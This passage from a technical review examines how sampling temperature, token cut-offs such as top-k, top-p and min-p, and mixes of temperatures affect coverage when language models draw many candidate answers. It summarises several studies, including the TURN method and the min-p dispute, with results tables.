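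Jeong also proves that, under two general conditions, the best temperature stays the same or rises as n grows. First, at every temperature, a small rise in temperature must increase p by a larger percentage, or reduce it by a smaller one, on questions with lower p than on questions with higher p. This ensures that wherever a small rise in temperature improves coverage at one budget, it does not reduce coverage at any larger budget. Second, coverage must have a single peak as temperature varies at each budget.

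The proof uses the formula for the change in coverage, which weights each question's percentage response by p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Moving from n candidates to a larger number m multiplies that weight by (1 − p)^(m−n), which is largest where p is smallest. This shifts weight toward the hard questions, which by assumption respond best to a higher temperature, so the weighted average response can only go up.

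The condition can fail, and Jeong gives an example where it does. A fifth of the questions have p = 0.7 − 0.6T and the rest have p = 0.2 + 0.6T. With one candidate the best temperature is 1, because raising the temperature helps the larger group. But at T = 1 the smaller group has a p of only 0.1, against 0.8 for the larger, so the questions that were easier at T = 0 are now harder. Extra candidates put more weight on these questions, which do better at lower temperatures. The best temperature falls to 0.97 at n = 2 and 0.72 at n = 3, and it approaches 0.42 for large n.

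Jeong's work is purely theoretical. Orly and colleagues measured which single temperature worked best for each model, benchmark and budget.

| Benchmark | Model | n = 1 | n = 16 | n = 256 | n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-OSS 20B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| | Mistral 7B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
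| MATH-500 | GPT-OSS 20B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| | Mistral 7B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Hi-ToM | GPT-OSS 20B | 1.125 | 1.275 | 1.5 | 1.575 |
| | Mistral 7B | 1.425 | 1.575 | 1.8 | 1.875 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.575 |

The best temperature was higher at 1,024 candidates than at one in ten of the twelve rows, and the same in the other two. Most of the rise came between 1 and 16 candidates. For Hi-ToM, Orly and colleagues analysed only the questions that each model had seldom answered correctly in a first round. Every question has 15 options, so a random guess is right one time in 15. Temperatures as high as 3.0 may help there partly because they spread the guesses over more options.

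The budget also determines which questions gain most from a better temperature. Suppose a better temperature raises p by a tenth of its value, and the budget is 100 candidates. A question whose p goes from 0.01 to 0.011 gains 3.5 points of coverage. One that goes from 0.1 to 0.11 gains only about 0.002 points, because 100 candidates already solve it almost every time. One that goes from 0.001 to 0.0011 gains 0.9 points. The largest gain comes where the hardness is close to n, which Orly and colleagues call the Goldilocks effect. The temperature for 100 candidates should therefore suit questions of hardness around 100.

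So the mix of easy and hard questions used for tuning need not match the real one closely. Orly and colleagues tested this by choosing temperatures on thousands of randomly reweighted versions of each benchmark and scoring each choice on the original. With moderately distorted mixes, about 99% of the choices lost less than a tenth of the best temperature's coverage, and about 90% did so even with severe distortion. Larger losses were more common with small budgets. For Mistral on programming problems with four candidates, the most distorted mixes led to a loss of a tenth or more about 30% of the time.

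Slocum and colleagues saw the same pattern when they split problems by difficulty. They trained a Mistral model on a large set of AI-generated preference ratings and sampled up to 128 answers to problems from two maths sets. T = 1 did best on easy and medium problems. On hard problems, a somewhat higher temperature did worse than T = 1 at small budgets but better at larger ones. Raising the temperature only to 1.2, however, gave poor results in nearly every test.

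How much the best temperature rises with n also depends on the verifier. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, varied n and T together for two small Gemma models on competition maths. The best temperature rose strongly with n when they measured coverage. When a fallible verifier had to pick the answer, accuracy generally fell as n grew, and it fell faster at higher temperatures. A high temperature that suits 100 candidates and a proof checker can therefore be wrong for a scoring model that makes mistakes.

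### Finding a temperature without answer keys

Tuning the temperature by trial requires questions with known answers. Du and colleagues' method, TURN (Turning Point Temperature Selection), avoids this by using entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of token i. It is zero when one token is certain and large when many tokens are about equally likely.

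Du and colleagues generated answers at a range of temperatures and computed the average entropy per token. It rose slowly at first, then sharply. The sharp rise must come from the sampled text, because entropy stayed low when they made the model follow its own greedy answer word for word and computed it at the higher temperatures. Temperature also flattens the probabilities directly, but that alone doesn't explain the rise. Above some temperature, the sampled answers go off course, and the model then becomes less sure at every step that follows.

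TURN locates the start of the jump:

1. Choose a question at random from the task and generate one answer at each temperature from 0 upwards in steps of 0.1, recording the average entropy per token.
2. Repeat with more questions and average the entropy at each temperature.
3. Take the logarithm of these averages. Slow growth makes the logarithm curve bend downwards, and faster-than-exponential growth makes it bend upwards.
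4. Find the lowest temperature at which the curve begins to bend upwards. This is the turning point.
5. Use the turning point for majority voting, or the turning point plus 0.1 for best-of-n.

Best-of-n gets the extra 0.1 because it needs only one correct candidate, while a vote needs the correct answer to be the most common. Across 13 models on competition maths, the middle of the range of good temperatures averaged 0.78 for best-of-n and 0.68 for voting, a difference of 0.092. Du and colleagues rounded this to 0.1 and applied it unchanged to programming tasks. Their best-of-n used unit tests as a perfect verifier, so it measured coverage. Chow and colleagues' findings make the extra 0.1 hard to justify when the verifier is fallible.

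They also built a small error model to explain the jump. At each step, the simulated generator picks an improper token with probability x. For a constant α larger than 1, an improper token raises x to 1 − (1 − x)^α, and a proper one lowers it to x^α, but never below its starting value. With α = 2 and x = 0.1, one improper token raises x to 0.19, a second to 0.34 and a third to 0.57, so a short run of errors can turn into gibberish.

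Temperature changes the starting value of x. In the main simulation, 10 proper tokens have scores around 0, and 30,000 improper tokens each have a score of −10. If all ten proper tokens scored exactly 0, the starting x would be 0.0006% at T = 0.5, 0.19% at T = 0.7 and 12% at T = 1. Even without any snowballing, a 512-token answer would contain no improper token 99.7% of the time at T = 0.5, 38% at T = 0.7 and practically never at T = 1. This is why quality stays fairly steady as temperature rises and then drops sharply.

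The simulated entropy curve has the same flat stretch and sudden climb as the real ones, and changing α between 1.5 and 3 hardly moved the turning point. However, the simulation leaves out an important kind of error: improper tokens with high scores, such as a wrong fact that the language model has learned firmly. Lowering the temperature does not prevent these errors.

Du and colleagues tested TURN on 13 models for each of two tasks, majority voting on 200 competition maths problems and best-of-n on 100 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. Most of the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers drew 256 candidates per question at each temperature and compared accuracy at n = 128. Accuracy at the temperature TURN chose was within two points of accuracy at the best temperature for 12 of the 13 models on maths and 11 of the 13 on code. The table gives the average accuracy loss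 against each model's best temperature.

| Temperature | Loss on maths (vote) | Loss on code (best-of-n) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.6 points | 22.5 points |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 10.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| 1.1 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| TURN | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| TURN without the extra 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

TURN beat every fixed temperature on both tasks, but its lead over the best fixed one was only half a point on maths and 0.4 on code, or about one maths problem per model and less than half a programming task. Someone who already knew to use 0.7 for the maths vote and 0.9 for the code would have gained little from it. The method is more useful for an unfamiliar model, because the wrong fixed temperature can lower the score a lot and the measurement takes little compute. For one Llama model, 40 rounds of sampling were enough to bring the loss down to 0.2 points.

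The best temperature also varied with a model's training. Models tuned for the task at hand did best at about 0.9 to 1.1, and general-purpose models at about 0.5 to 0.7. Du and colleagues suggest that a specialised model can explore more widely without producing poor answers. Models with lower entropy on a task at T = 0.5 tended to have higher best temperatures, so measuring entropy first can give a rough idea of which temperature will work best.

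TURN's formula doesn't include the budget. Du and colleagues tuned and evaluated it at 128 candidates, and they note that the range of good temperatures changes slowly beyond about 32. Lower temperatures tended to do better with small budgets in their experiments, so TURN's choice is probably too high for a budget of two or three candidates.

### Why single answers hide most of the effect

Several recent experiments seem to show that temperature hardly matters. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) used 1,094 questions to test how fully four open models could recall uncommon knowledge at T = 0 and T = 1. The share of complete answers differed by at most 0.46 percentage points for any model, with no statistically significant change. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, also from 2026, reports accuracy on maths problems of 31.4%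 at T = 0, 32.1% at both 0.4 and 0.7, and 29.5% at T = 1. Each figure comes from 156 runs, so the middle temperatures produced only one more correct answer than greedy decoding (T = 0) and four more than T = 1.

In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) ran Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on five benchmarks, with 1,024 candidates per question at each temperature from 0.1 to 1.2. The average accuracy of a single candidate was nearly identical across that range. Coverage, measured on the same candidates, was also similar at small budgets on a set of hard competition maths problems, but it differed more between temperatures as the number of candidates grew. Most of the average comes from easy questions that the model solves at any temperature, so a hard question that it solves once in several hundred tries barely affects it.

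Average accuracy does not always stay flat as temperature rises, especially for older and smaller models. In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared greedy decoding with sampling at T = 1. With sampling, Qwen2-7B dropped from 83.5% to 72.0% on school maths, and Llama-3-8B dropped from 58.5% to 31.8% on Python problems. The much larger GPT-4-Turbo lost only 0.7 points on the maths and 5.5 on the code. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, sampling sometimes scored slightly higher and sometimes slightly lower. Those questions have only a few possible answers, so a slip in the wording seldom changes the choice. At T = 1.5, Llama-3-8B struggled to solve the maths and coding problems at all.

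A moderate temperature sometimes beats greedy decoding. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* reports 2026 tests of Qwen3-32B with its parameters compressed to two bits each. Accuracy rose from 60.6% with greedy decoding to 65.0% at T = 0.6. The compressed model often got stuck repeating itself, and sampling cut the share of answers with these loops from 28.8% to 18.0%. A compressed 8B version stayed at 16% to 17% accuracy at both settings, with almost every answer looping or reaching the length limit.

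Coverage can change a lot with temperature even where the average really is flat. Orly and colleagues found this with Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench. Their percentages include only the problems that the model solved at least 0.1% of the time at its best temperature.

| T | Coverage, n = 1 | n = 16 | n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58.5% | 67.4% | 75.4% |
| 0.5 | 58.0% | 76.6% | 91.5% |
| 1.0 | 57.3% | 79.8% | 95.5% |
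| 1.5 | 56.3% | 79.3% | 94.8% |
| 2.0 | 50.1% | 76.1% | 91.3% |
| 3.0 | 11.3% | 49.4% | 69.1% |

The single-candidate success rate varies by only 2.2 points between T = 0.1 and T = 1.5. At T = 0.1 the model writes almost the same program each time, so p is close to 0 or 1 on most problems. Its 58.5% comes largely from problems it nearly always solves, where further candidates add little. At T = 1 the average p is about the same, but more problems have an intermediate p, and on those a second or tenth candidate has a real chance of succeeding where the first failed.

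With one sample per problem, T = 0.1 scores about one point higher than T = 1 for this model, so a developer who tested only that way would choose it. With 16 candidates per problem, that choice would lower coverage by 12 points.

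## What top-k and other token cut-offs add or rule out

Temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less probable, but only top-k and similar rules remove them altogether. This matters more for longer answers. If the tokens outside the 50 most likely have a combined probability of 0.1% at each step, about 63% of 1,000-token answers will contain at least one of them, while setting k = 50 excludes them all.

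### Answers that no number of candidates can reach

In the example with four possible tokens, k = 2 removes C and D. If D is a mistake the model could make at ten points in the answer, every candidate now avoids it, compared with 27% of candidates at T = 2 with no cut-off. If D is instead the only way to the right answer, the chance that at least one of ten candidates finds it drops from 73% to zero, and sampling more candidates doesn't help.

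Changing the temperature doesn't restore D, so eight candidates drawn at eight temperatures, all with k = 2, will never include an answer that needs D. Raising k to 4 for one of the eight would make such an answer possible.

A cut-off makes a question unsolvable only if every correct answer needs an excluded token somewhere. Most tasks have many correct answers, since a program can use different variable names and a proof can start from a different step, so this probably happens less often than the example suggests. When it does happen, it is hard to notice because the question just looks very difficult.

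### Cut-offs that loosen as the temperature rises

Top-k always keeps the same number of tokens, while top-p keeps as many as it takes to reach a chosen total probability, such as 90%. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. If the software applies temperature first and the cut-off second, top-p and min-p let in more tokens as the temperature rises. These are the tokens that each rule keeps in the four-token example:

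| Rule | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 2 | A, B | A, B | A, B |
| Top-p, 0.9 | A, B | A, B, C | A, B, C, D |
| Min-p, 0.1 | A, B | A, B, C | A, B, C, D |

Temperature raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T. A min-p value of m therefore keeps a token if its original probability is at least m^T times the top token's. With m = 0.1, that threshold is a tenth of the top token's original probability at T = 1 and a hundredth at T = 2. D is originally a twelfth as likely as A, so min-p removes it at T = 1 but keeps it at T = 2.

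The change is much larger with a real vocabulary. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, counted the tokens that each rule kept at each step while ten open models wrote long stories. Raising T from 1 to 2 increased the median number of tokens kept from 1 to 14 for min-p at 0.1. For top-p at 0.9, the median rose from 2 to about 90,000, most of the vocabulary, because so many tiny probabilities add up.

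Applying the cut-off before temperature prevents this. The cut-off then uses the model's original probabilities, so it keeps the same tokens at every temperature, and temperature only changes how the probability is shared among them. Hugging Face Transformers, vLLM and SGLang, three widely used programs for running models, apply temperature first by default, while llama.cpp applies it last. The same min-p value and temperature can therefore leave different tokens to sample from in different programs. The order makes no difference for top-k.

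Roush and colleagues tested applying temperature before and after the token cut-off. They had four models write 8,000 tokens and another language model grade the text from 1 to 10. At T = 2, min-p scored 2.6 with temperature first and 4.6 with temperature last, the same as its score at T = 1. Top-p improved from 1.0 to 2.7 but stayed below its 4.7 at T = 1, because even at T = 1 it keeps many unlikely tokens when the model is unsure. Top-k with k = 50 scored 1.4 in both orders.

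### Why a tight cut-off makes high temperatures safe and also pointless

A top-k cut-off of 50 keeps too many tokens when one token has nearly all the probability. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.99 and the next 49 share the remaining 1% equally. With k = 50, the model picks something other than the top token 1% of the time at T = 1 and 41% of the time at T = 2. With k = 2, it does so 1.4% of the time at T = 2.

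But a k of 2 also limits the effect of temperature, because raising it can only bring the same two tokens closer to even odds.

Roush and colleagues saw both effects in coding agents, which issue up to a few hundred commands to fix a real bug. They ran a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 bug reports. One rule they tried, top-nσ, keeps the tokens whose scores lie within n standard deviations of the highest score. (This n is not the number of candidates.) Temperature divides the scores and their standard deviation by the same number, so top-nσ keeps the same tokens at every temperature. The table shows the share of bugs fixed.

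| Rule | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut-off | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 37% | 3% | 0% |
| Top-p, 0.9 | 36% | 1% | 0% |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 35% | 50% | 16% |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 36% | 45% | 51% |

One stray character can make a command unreadable. At T = 1.5, agents using top-k issued an average of 15 malformed commands per bug, compared with 0.08 for agents using top-nσ.

The rise from 36% to 51% for top-nσ is weak evidence that a higher temperature helps, because runs with top-nσ fixed 46% of 100 new bug reports at both T = 1 and T = 2. In the story-writing runs, top-nσ kept only one token at about half of all steps, so temperature had no effect at those steps.

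Tight cut-offs can also make long texts more repetitive. When Roush and colleagues forced models to write 16,000 tokens at T = 1, at least 95% of the texts ended in a repeating loop under top-p, min-p and top-nσ, compared with 56% with k = 50 and 41% with no cut-off. However, the graders rated the endings about equally poor in every case.

Most of these differences appear only above T = 1, and at T = 1 the rules performed about the same on nearly every benchmark. One larger model, Gemma-4-31B, showed no clear difference even at T = 1.5. But on programming problems, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's score with top-p at 0.95 fell from 60.9% at T = 1 to 50.6% at T = 1.3, while its score with min-p stayed at about 63%. Some models with large budgets do best in that temperature range, so the cut-off could matter when someone raises the temperature because they are drawing many candidates. Roush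 and colleagues scored answers one at a time and did not measure coverage.

### Changing k from one run to the next

In their study of majority voting, Wang and colleagues used k = 40 for three of the four models and no top-k for the fourth, OpenAI's GPT-3. On school maths, voting added 17.9 points both for the newer version of GPT-3, with no cut-off, and for PaLM, with k = 40. This match is only suggestive because the models differ, but they also compared sampling methods and parameters directly and concluded that voting was generally robust to the choice.

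That robustness may not extend to coverage. If an answer depends on a token so unlikely that k = 40 removes it, that answer would seldom have won the vote, but it could still have counted towards coverage.

Troshin and colleagues drew 25 candidates per question from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school and competition maths. They varied the temperature under each sampling rule and plotted accuracy against the variety of wording among the correct answers. Top-k, top-p, min-p and two other rules mostly followed the same curve, and none was clearly best. On this evidence, the choice of rule matters much less than the temperature.

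The largest sweep over k was part of a dispute about min-p. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p to get varied text at high temperatures without losing coherence. The paper reported better results than other samplers across benchmarks and temperatures, and said human readers rated min-p's text higher than top-p's. It was selected for a talk at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

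In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined the evidence and rejected both claims. The original human study had also collected ratings for plain sampling, a third of all its scores, but the original paper left them out. Schaeffer and colleagues included these ratings and ran 12 comparisons of min-p with plain sampling or top-p, covering quality and diversity at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five, but in only one after correcting for the number of tests. Nguyen and colleagues then ran a second human study, in which min-p did better only in conditions where every sampler's scores were lower than in the other conditions.

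On the benchmarks, the critics focused on how much each method had been tuned. Trying more settings for a method raises its best score, partly by luck. One of the original evaluations tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and ten times as many as for plain sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore ran their own sweep on school maths, with 31 temperatures from 0 to 3 and six cut-off values for each rule (10 to 200 for top-k). They drew the same number of settings at random for each sampler, recorded the best score, and averaged over 150 repeats.

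Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the other samplers. When the original team pointed out that the prompts used the wrong format for most of the models, the critics reran the sweep and got nearly the same result, with min-p ahead on 2 of 12 models. They concede that min-p may sometimes help at high temperatures, but note that every sampler does worse at those temperatures than at ordinary ones.

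Both sides can be partly right. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) compared four cut-off rules with plain sampling on thirteen models. The rules raised accuracy only where a high temperature had already lowered it, and they helped more when the drop was larger. Lowering the temperature recovered most of the loss just as well. The long-context study's results fit this pattern, though three of its five authors also worked on the original min-p paper.

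So for someone who wants one good answer, min-p mostly makes up for a loss in quality that a lower temperature would have avoided. It could be more useful to someone drawing many candidates, who has a reason to raise the temperature.

### Different cut-offs within one set of candidates

Hardly any published work varies k within one set of candidates. The experiments above varied k only between runs, so there is little direct evidence on whether a mix of k values beats one good k.

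In the closest test, which used min-p, Orly and colleagues took 648 questions that the small Qwen3-0.6B model seldom answered correctly from Hi-ToM, a multiple-choice benchmark about characters' beliefs. They fixed the temperature at 1.5 and tried ten min-p values from 0 to 0.7. They compared giving every candidate the same value with spreading the candidates evenly over all ten. The table shows coverage with a single value divided by coverage with the even spread, so a figure above 1 means the single value had higher coverage.

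| Min-p value | n = 1 | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no cut-off) | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 0.001 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 1.08 | 1.01 |
| 0.01 | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 1.02 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

A well-chosen single value beat the even spread at every budget. Even the best mix of values came within 0.003 of the best single value on this scale, so mixing gained almost nothing. The best value fell from 0.01 with up to six candidates to 0.001 with 24 or more. Harder questions also did best with smaller values, which remove fewer tokens. A large budget therefore works better with a looser cut-off, just as it usually works better with a higher temperature.

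Min-p also made higher temperatures usable. With 16 candidates, the best min-p value covered 72.5% of the questions at T = 2 and 69.0% at T = 1.5. The T = 2 result was about seven points above the best temperature without a cut-off. For Mistral 7B at T = 2, min-p raised coverage with 16 candidates from 46.5% to 53.2%. By 1,024 candidates the advantage had gone, with 97.1% for min-p and 98.0% for plain sampling, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. We would expect this if the cut-off makes a few answers very hard or impossible to reach, since those answers matter most when many candidates are sampled.

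But these gains may be weak evidence of better reasoning. With 15 options per question, 16 random guesses would include the right answer for 67% of the questions and 64 would include it for 99%, more than either model managed with 64 candidates. On such questions, min-p may help mainly by keeping the text readable while the model spreads its guesses over more options. Orly and colleagues ran the min-p test only on this benchmark. Results could differ on programming or maths problems, where a random guess almost never works.

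## Mixing several temperatures in one set of candidates

The temperature at which a single candidate is most likely to be correct varies from question to question, but it does not depend on how many candidates are drawn. Nobody knows the best temperature for a new question in advance, so drawing some candidates at a low temperature and others at a high one hedges against a wrong choice.

*Scaling LLM Inference with Optimized Sample Compute Allocation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the benefit with two questions and two sampling settings. Setting A solves question 1 in 10% of attempts and question 2 in 1%, and setting B does the reverse. Ten candidates from setting A have a 65.1% chance of solving question 1 but only a 9.6% chance of solving question 2, an average of 37.3%. Ten from setting B give the same average. With five from each, the chance that all ten fail on a given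 question is 0.9⁵ × 0.99⁵, or 56.2%, so the chance of solving each question is 43.8%.

The size of the benefit depends on the budget:

| n | All from one setting | Half from each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.5% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 37.3% | 43.8% |
| 100 | 81.7% | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

With two candidates, coverage is close to the sum of their success rates, and that sum has the same average whether the candidates share one setting or use a mix. With 1,000 candidates, even the worse setting solves each question. At sizes in between, a single setting wastes dozens of candidates on the question it has already solved.

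The example leaves out settings between A and B, and one of those could do better than the mix. Five candidates each from A and B do as well as ten candidates with a 5.6% success rate on each question, because the square root of 0.9 × 0.99 is 0.944. If a setting between A and B solved each question 6% of the time, ten candidates from it would cover 46.1% and beat the mix. At 5%, they would cover 40.1% and do worse.

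### Dividing the budget between settings

With more settings and more questions, someone has to decide how many candidates each setting gets. If a question's success rates under m settings are p₁ to pₘ, and the software draws n₁ to nₘ candidates from them, the question stays unsolved with probability

(1 − p₁)^n₁ × (1 − p₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − pₘ)^nₘ

The best mix is the set of counts, adding up to n, that minimizes the average of this quantity over all questions. Trying every option is impractical because there are nearly five trillion ways to divide 64 candidates among 12 temperatures.

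A change of form makes the problem easy. The product equals exp(n₁ ln(1 − p₁) + … + nₘ ln(1 − pₘ)). The exponent is linear in the counts and the exponential function curves upwards, so the average over questions is convex, like the inside of a bowl. If the counts could be fractions, any division that no small change improves would be the best one overall. Zhang and colleagues use this in an algorithm they call OSCA:

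1. Draw 50 candidates from each setting on a set of training questions, and use the share that are correct as an estimate of each p.
2. Start from a random division of the budget.
3. Move one candidate from one setting to another whenever the move raises the estimated coverage.
4. Stop when no move helps.

Real counts are whole numbers, so the algorithm can stop slightly short of the best division, but it worked well in their tests.

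Jeong gives an exact test of whether some mix of two settings beats both settings on their own. A mix wins if, after n − 1 candidates from setting A have all failed, the last candidate is more likely to succeed when it comes from setting B, and the same holds with A and B swapped. In the example with ten candidates, nine failures from setting A make it 70% likely that the question is question 2. A tenth candidate would then succeed 3.7% of the time if it came from A and 7.3% if it came from B.

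Jeong also proves that the best mix never needs more settings than there are types of question, and shows that as the budget grows, its proportions approach whatever division makes the hardest type as easy as possible. For instance, if setting B solved question 2 only 4% of the time, about three quarters of the candidates in a large budget should come from B and one quarter from A.

### 1,024 candidates at each of twelve temperatures

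Wu and colleagues tested mixing on real models and reported large gains. They used four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. For each question, they drew 1,024 candidates at each of 12 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one greedy answer, and counted the question as solved if any of these 12,289 candidates was correct. They compared this with the share of questions solved by 1,024 candidates at T = 0.6, the temperature they describe as the default.

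The questions included all 30 problems from each of two years of AIME, a high-school maths competition. AIME answers are whole numbers that a model might guess, so when 32 or fewer of 1,024 candidates were correct, the team had GPT-5 check the reasoning and threw out correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. The table averages the four models' results on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Questions | 1,024 candidates at T = 0.6 | All temperatures | Gain |
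|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 46.7% | 56.7% | 10.0 points |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 51.7% | 59.2% | 7.5 |
| MATH-500, hardest level | 134 | 93.3% | 96.5% | 3.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 175 | 31.0% | 36.7% | 5.7 |
| Hi-ToM | 200 | 71.1% | 81.3% | 10.1 |

The gain averaged 7.3 points across all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Wu and colleagues explain the gain by differences in question difficulty. Easy questions have high success rates at every temperature, while some hard ones have a small chance of success at one temperature and none at another.

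One example is an AIME problem that asks how many times sin(7π sin(5x)) equals zero between 0 and 2π. At T = 0.7, Qwen3-4B solved it in 2 of 1,024 attempts. Both correct attempts used the fact that sin(5x) must be a multiple of 1/7 and counted the solutions for each multiple. At T = 0.9, no attempt used this method, and the typical attempt listed approximate crossing points and guessed.

The team also compared Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B-Preview, a version of the same model with further reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B never matched Polaris when it sampled many candidates at a single temperature. When it sampled across the whole range from 0 to 1.4, both models solved 27 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, though not the same 27.

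### How much of the gain came from the mix

The mixed runs had twelve times as many candidates as the baseline, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Extra candidates raise coverage even at a fixed temperature. In Orly and colleagues' data, Qwen3-8B at T = 0.6 covered 80.9% of programming problems with 32 candidates and 92.0% with 384. The 7.3 points therefore combine the effects of varying the temperature and using many more candidates. The comparison with Polaris has a similar flaw, because the trained model used only T = 1.4.

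Different temperatures can also appear to solve different questions by luck. The two successes at T = 0.7 and none at T = 0.9 could be chance, because if the true success rate were the same at both, two successes would come from the same temperature about half the time. Similarly, if a question had a success rate of 0.1% at all twelve temperatures, each batch of 1,024 candidates would miss it 36% of the time. The question would look solvable at about eight temperatures and unsolvable at four, and pooling all the batches would solve it almost every time. The pattern that Wu and colleagues found would then appear even if temperature had no effect.

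Only a comparison with equal budgets can separate the two effects. For this comparison, they drew 13,312 candidates from Qwen3-4B at T = 0.7 for each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, slightly more than in the mix. This larger set seemed to solve more problems than 1,024 candidates had, but GPT-5 judged the reasoning in the answers to those additional problems invalid. The mix scored 6.67 points higher than the 13,312 candidates at T = 0.7, a difference of two problems.

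That is half the gain the main results suggest for this model and benchmark, where the mix solved four more problems than T = 0.6. The other two evidently came from T = 0.7 being a better choice than 0.6, so a user could have gained the same two by changing only the temperature.

The control addresses the simplest objection, that any 13,000 candidates would have done as well. Another 12,288 candidates at T = 0.7 included no new valid solution, while about 11,000 at other temperatures included two. But two problems are weak evidence. If temperature made no difference, each extra problem would be about equally likely to be solved in either batch, so both would be solved only in the mix about a quarter of the time. Nobody has published the same control for the other 19 combinations.

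### Stopping early on easy questions

Wu and colleagues reduced the cost of mixing by ending the sampling early on questions that looked easy. They first dropped the temperatures from 0.1 to 0.3, since higher temperatures also produced the answers found there. Then the software worked in rounds:

1. Draw one more candidate at each remaining temperature.
2. At each temperature, check whether at least 80% of the candidates so far give the same final answer.
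3. If every temperature passes, compare their most common answers.
4. If these all agree, treat the question as easy and stop. Otherwise, start another round.

The vote is used only to determine when to stop sampling, and coverage is still computed over every candidate drawn. Stopping this way saved 27% to 46% of the compute, depending on the model, averaged over the five benchmarks.

Much of the saving came from dropping three of the twelve temperatures, which cut the budget by a quarter. With Qwen3-0.6B, the total saving on each AIME set was exactly 25.0%, so stopping early based on the vote saved almost nothing more. With Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the saving reached 54.4%.

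Coverage stayed the same on all the maths and programming benchmarks, but on Hi-ToM it fell from 92.0% to 86.5% for Qwen3-4B and from 55.0% to 42.0% for Qwen3-1.7B. Weak models sometimes give the same wrong answer at every temperature, and the vote then stops the sampling before a correct candidate appears. Someone with a reliable verifier, such as unit tests, doesn't need the vote and can stop at the first candidate that passes.

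### The best mix against one tuned temperature

Orly and colleagues compared mixes with single temperatures at equal budgets. Their temperature profiles give each question's p at each temperature for four models and three benchmarks. From these they calculated coverage for every budget up to 1,024. They found the best mix by solving the fractional version of the allocation problem and then searching nearby whole-number allocations. To keep the comparison fair, they also chose the mix using all questions but one, scored it on the one left out, and repeated this for every question.

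The best mix had about 10% higher coverage at some budgets than a single temperature used at every budget, but it lost nearly all of that advantage when compared with a temperature chosen for each budget. The table shows coverage for Mistral 7B on LiveCodeBench. The even spread gives each of 16 temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0 the same share of candidates.

| n | T = 0.3 | T = 0.9 | Best single T | Even spread | Best mix |
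|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6% | 15.4% | 18.6% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| 16 | 38.0% | 47.4% | 47.5% | 41.9% | 47.5% |
| 128 | 55.3% | 74.4% | 74.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| 512 | 66.0% | 89.0% | 89.1% | 83.3% | 89.1% |

The best mix had no visible lead over the best single temperature in any of these rows. When both were chosen and scored on the same questions, its lead was at most half a point for all four models on this benchmark, at any budget up to 512. On held-out questions, sometimes the mix was ahead and sometimes the single temperature was, by no more than about a point.

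The even spread, which is the scheme Wu and colleagues recommend, did worse than a tuned temperature almost everywhere. These figures show how much higher coverage was with the best single temperature, as a percentage of the even spread's coverage:

| Benchmark | n | GPT-OSS 20B | Mistral 7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 16 | 4.5% | 13.5% | 4.6% | 51.6% |
| | 1,024 | 1.3% | 5.2% | 1.9% | 8.9% |
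| MATH-500 | 16 | 1.5% | 11.3% | 1.2% | 5.1% |
| | 1,024 | 0.3% | 1.8% | −0.2% | 0.3% |
| Hi-ToM | 16 | 32.0% | 44.7% | 74.0% | 31.5% |
| | 1,024 | 0.1% | 6.2% | 7.5% | 0.4% |

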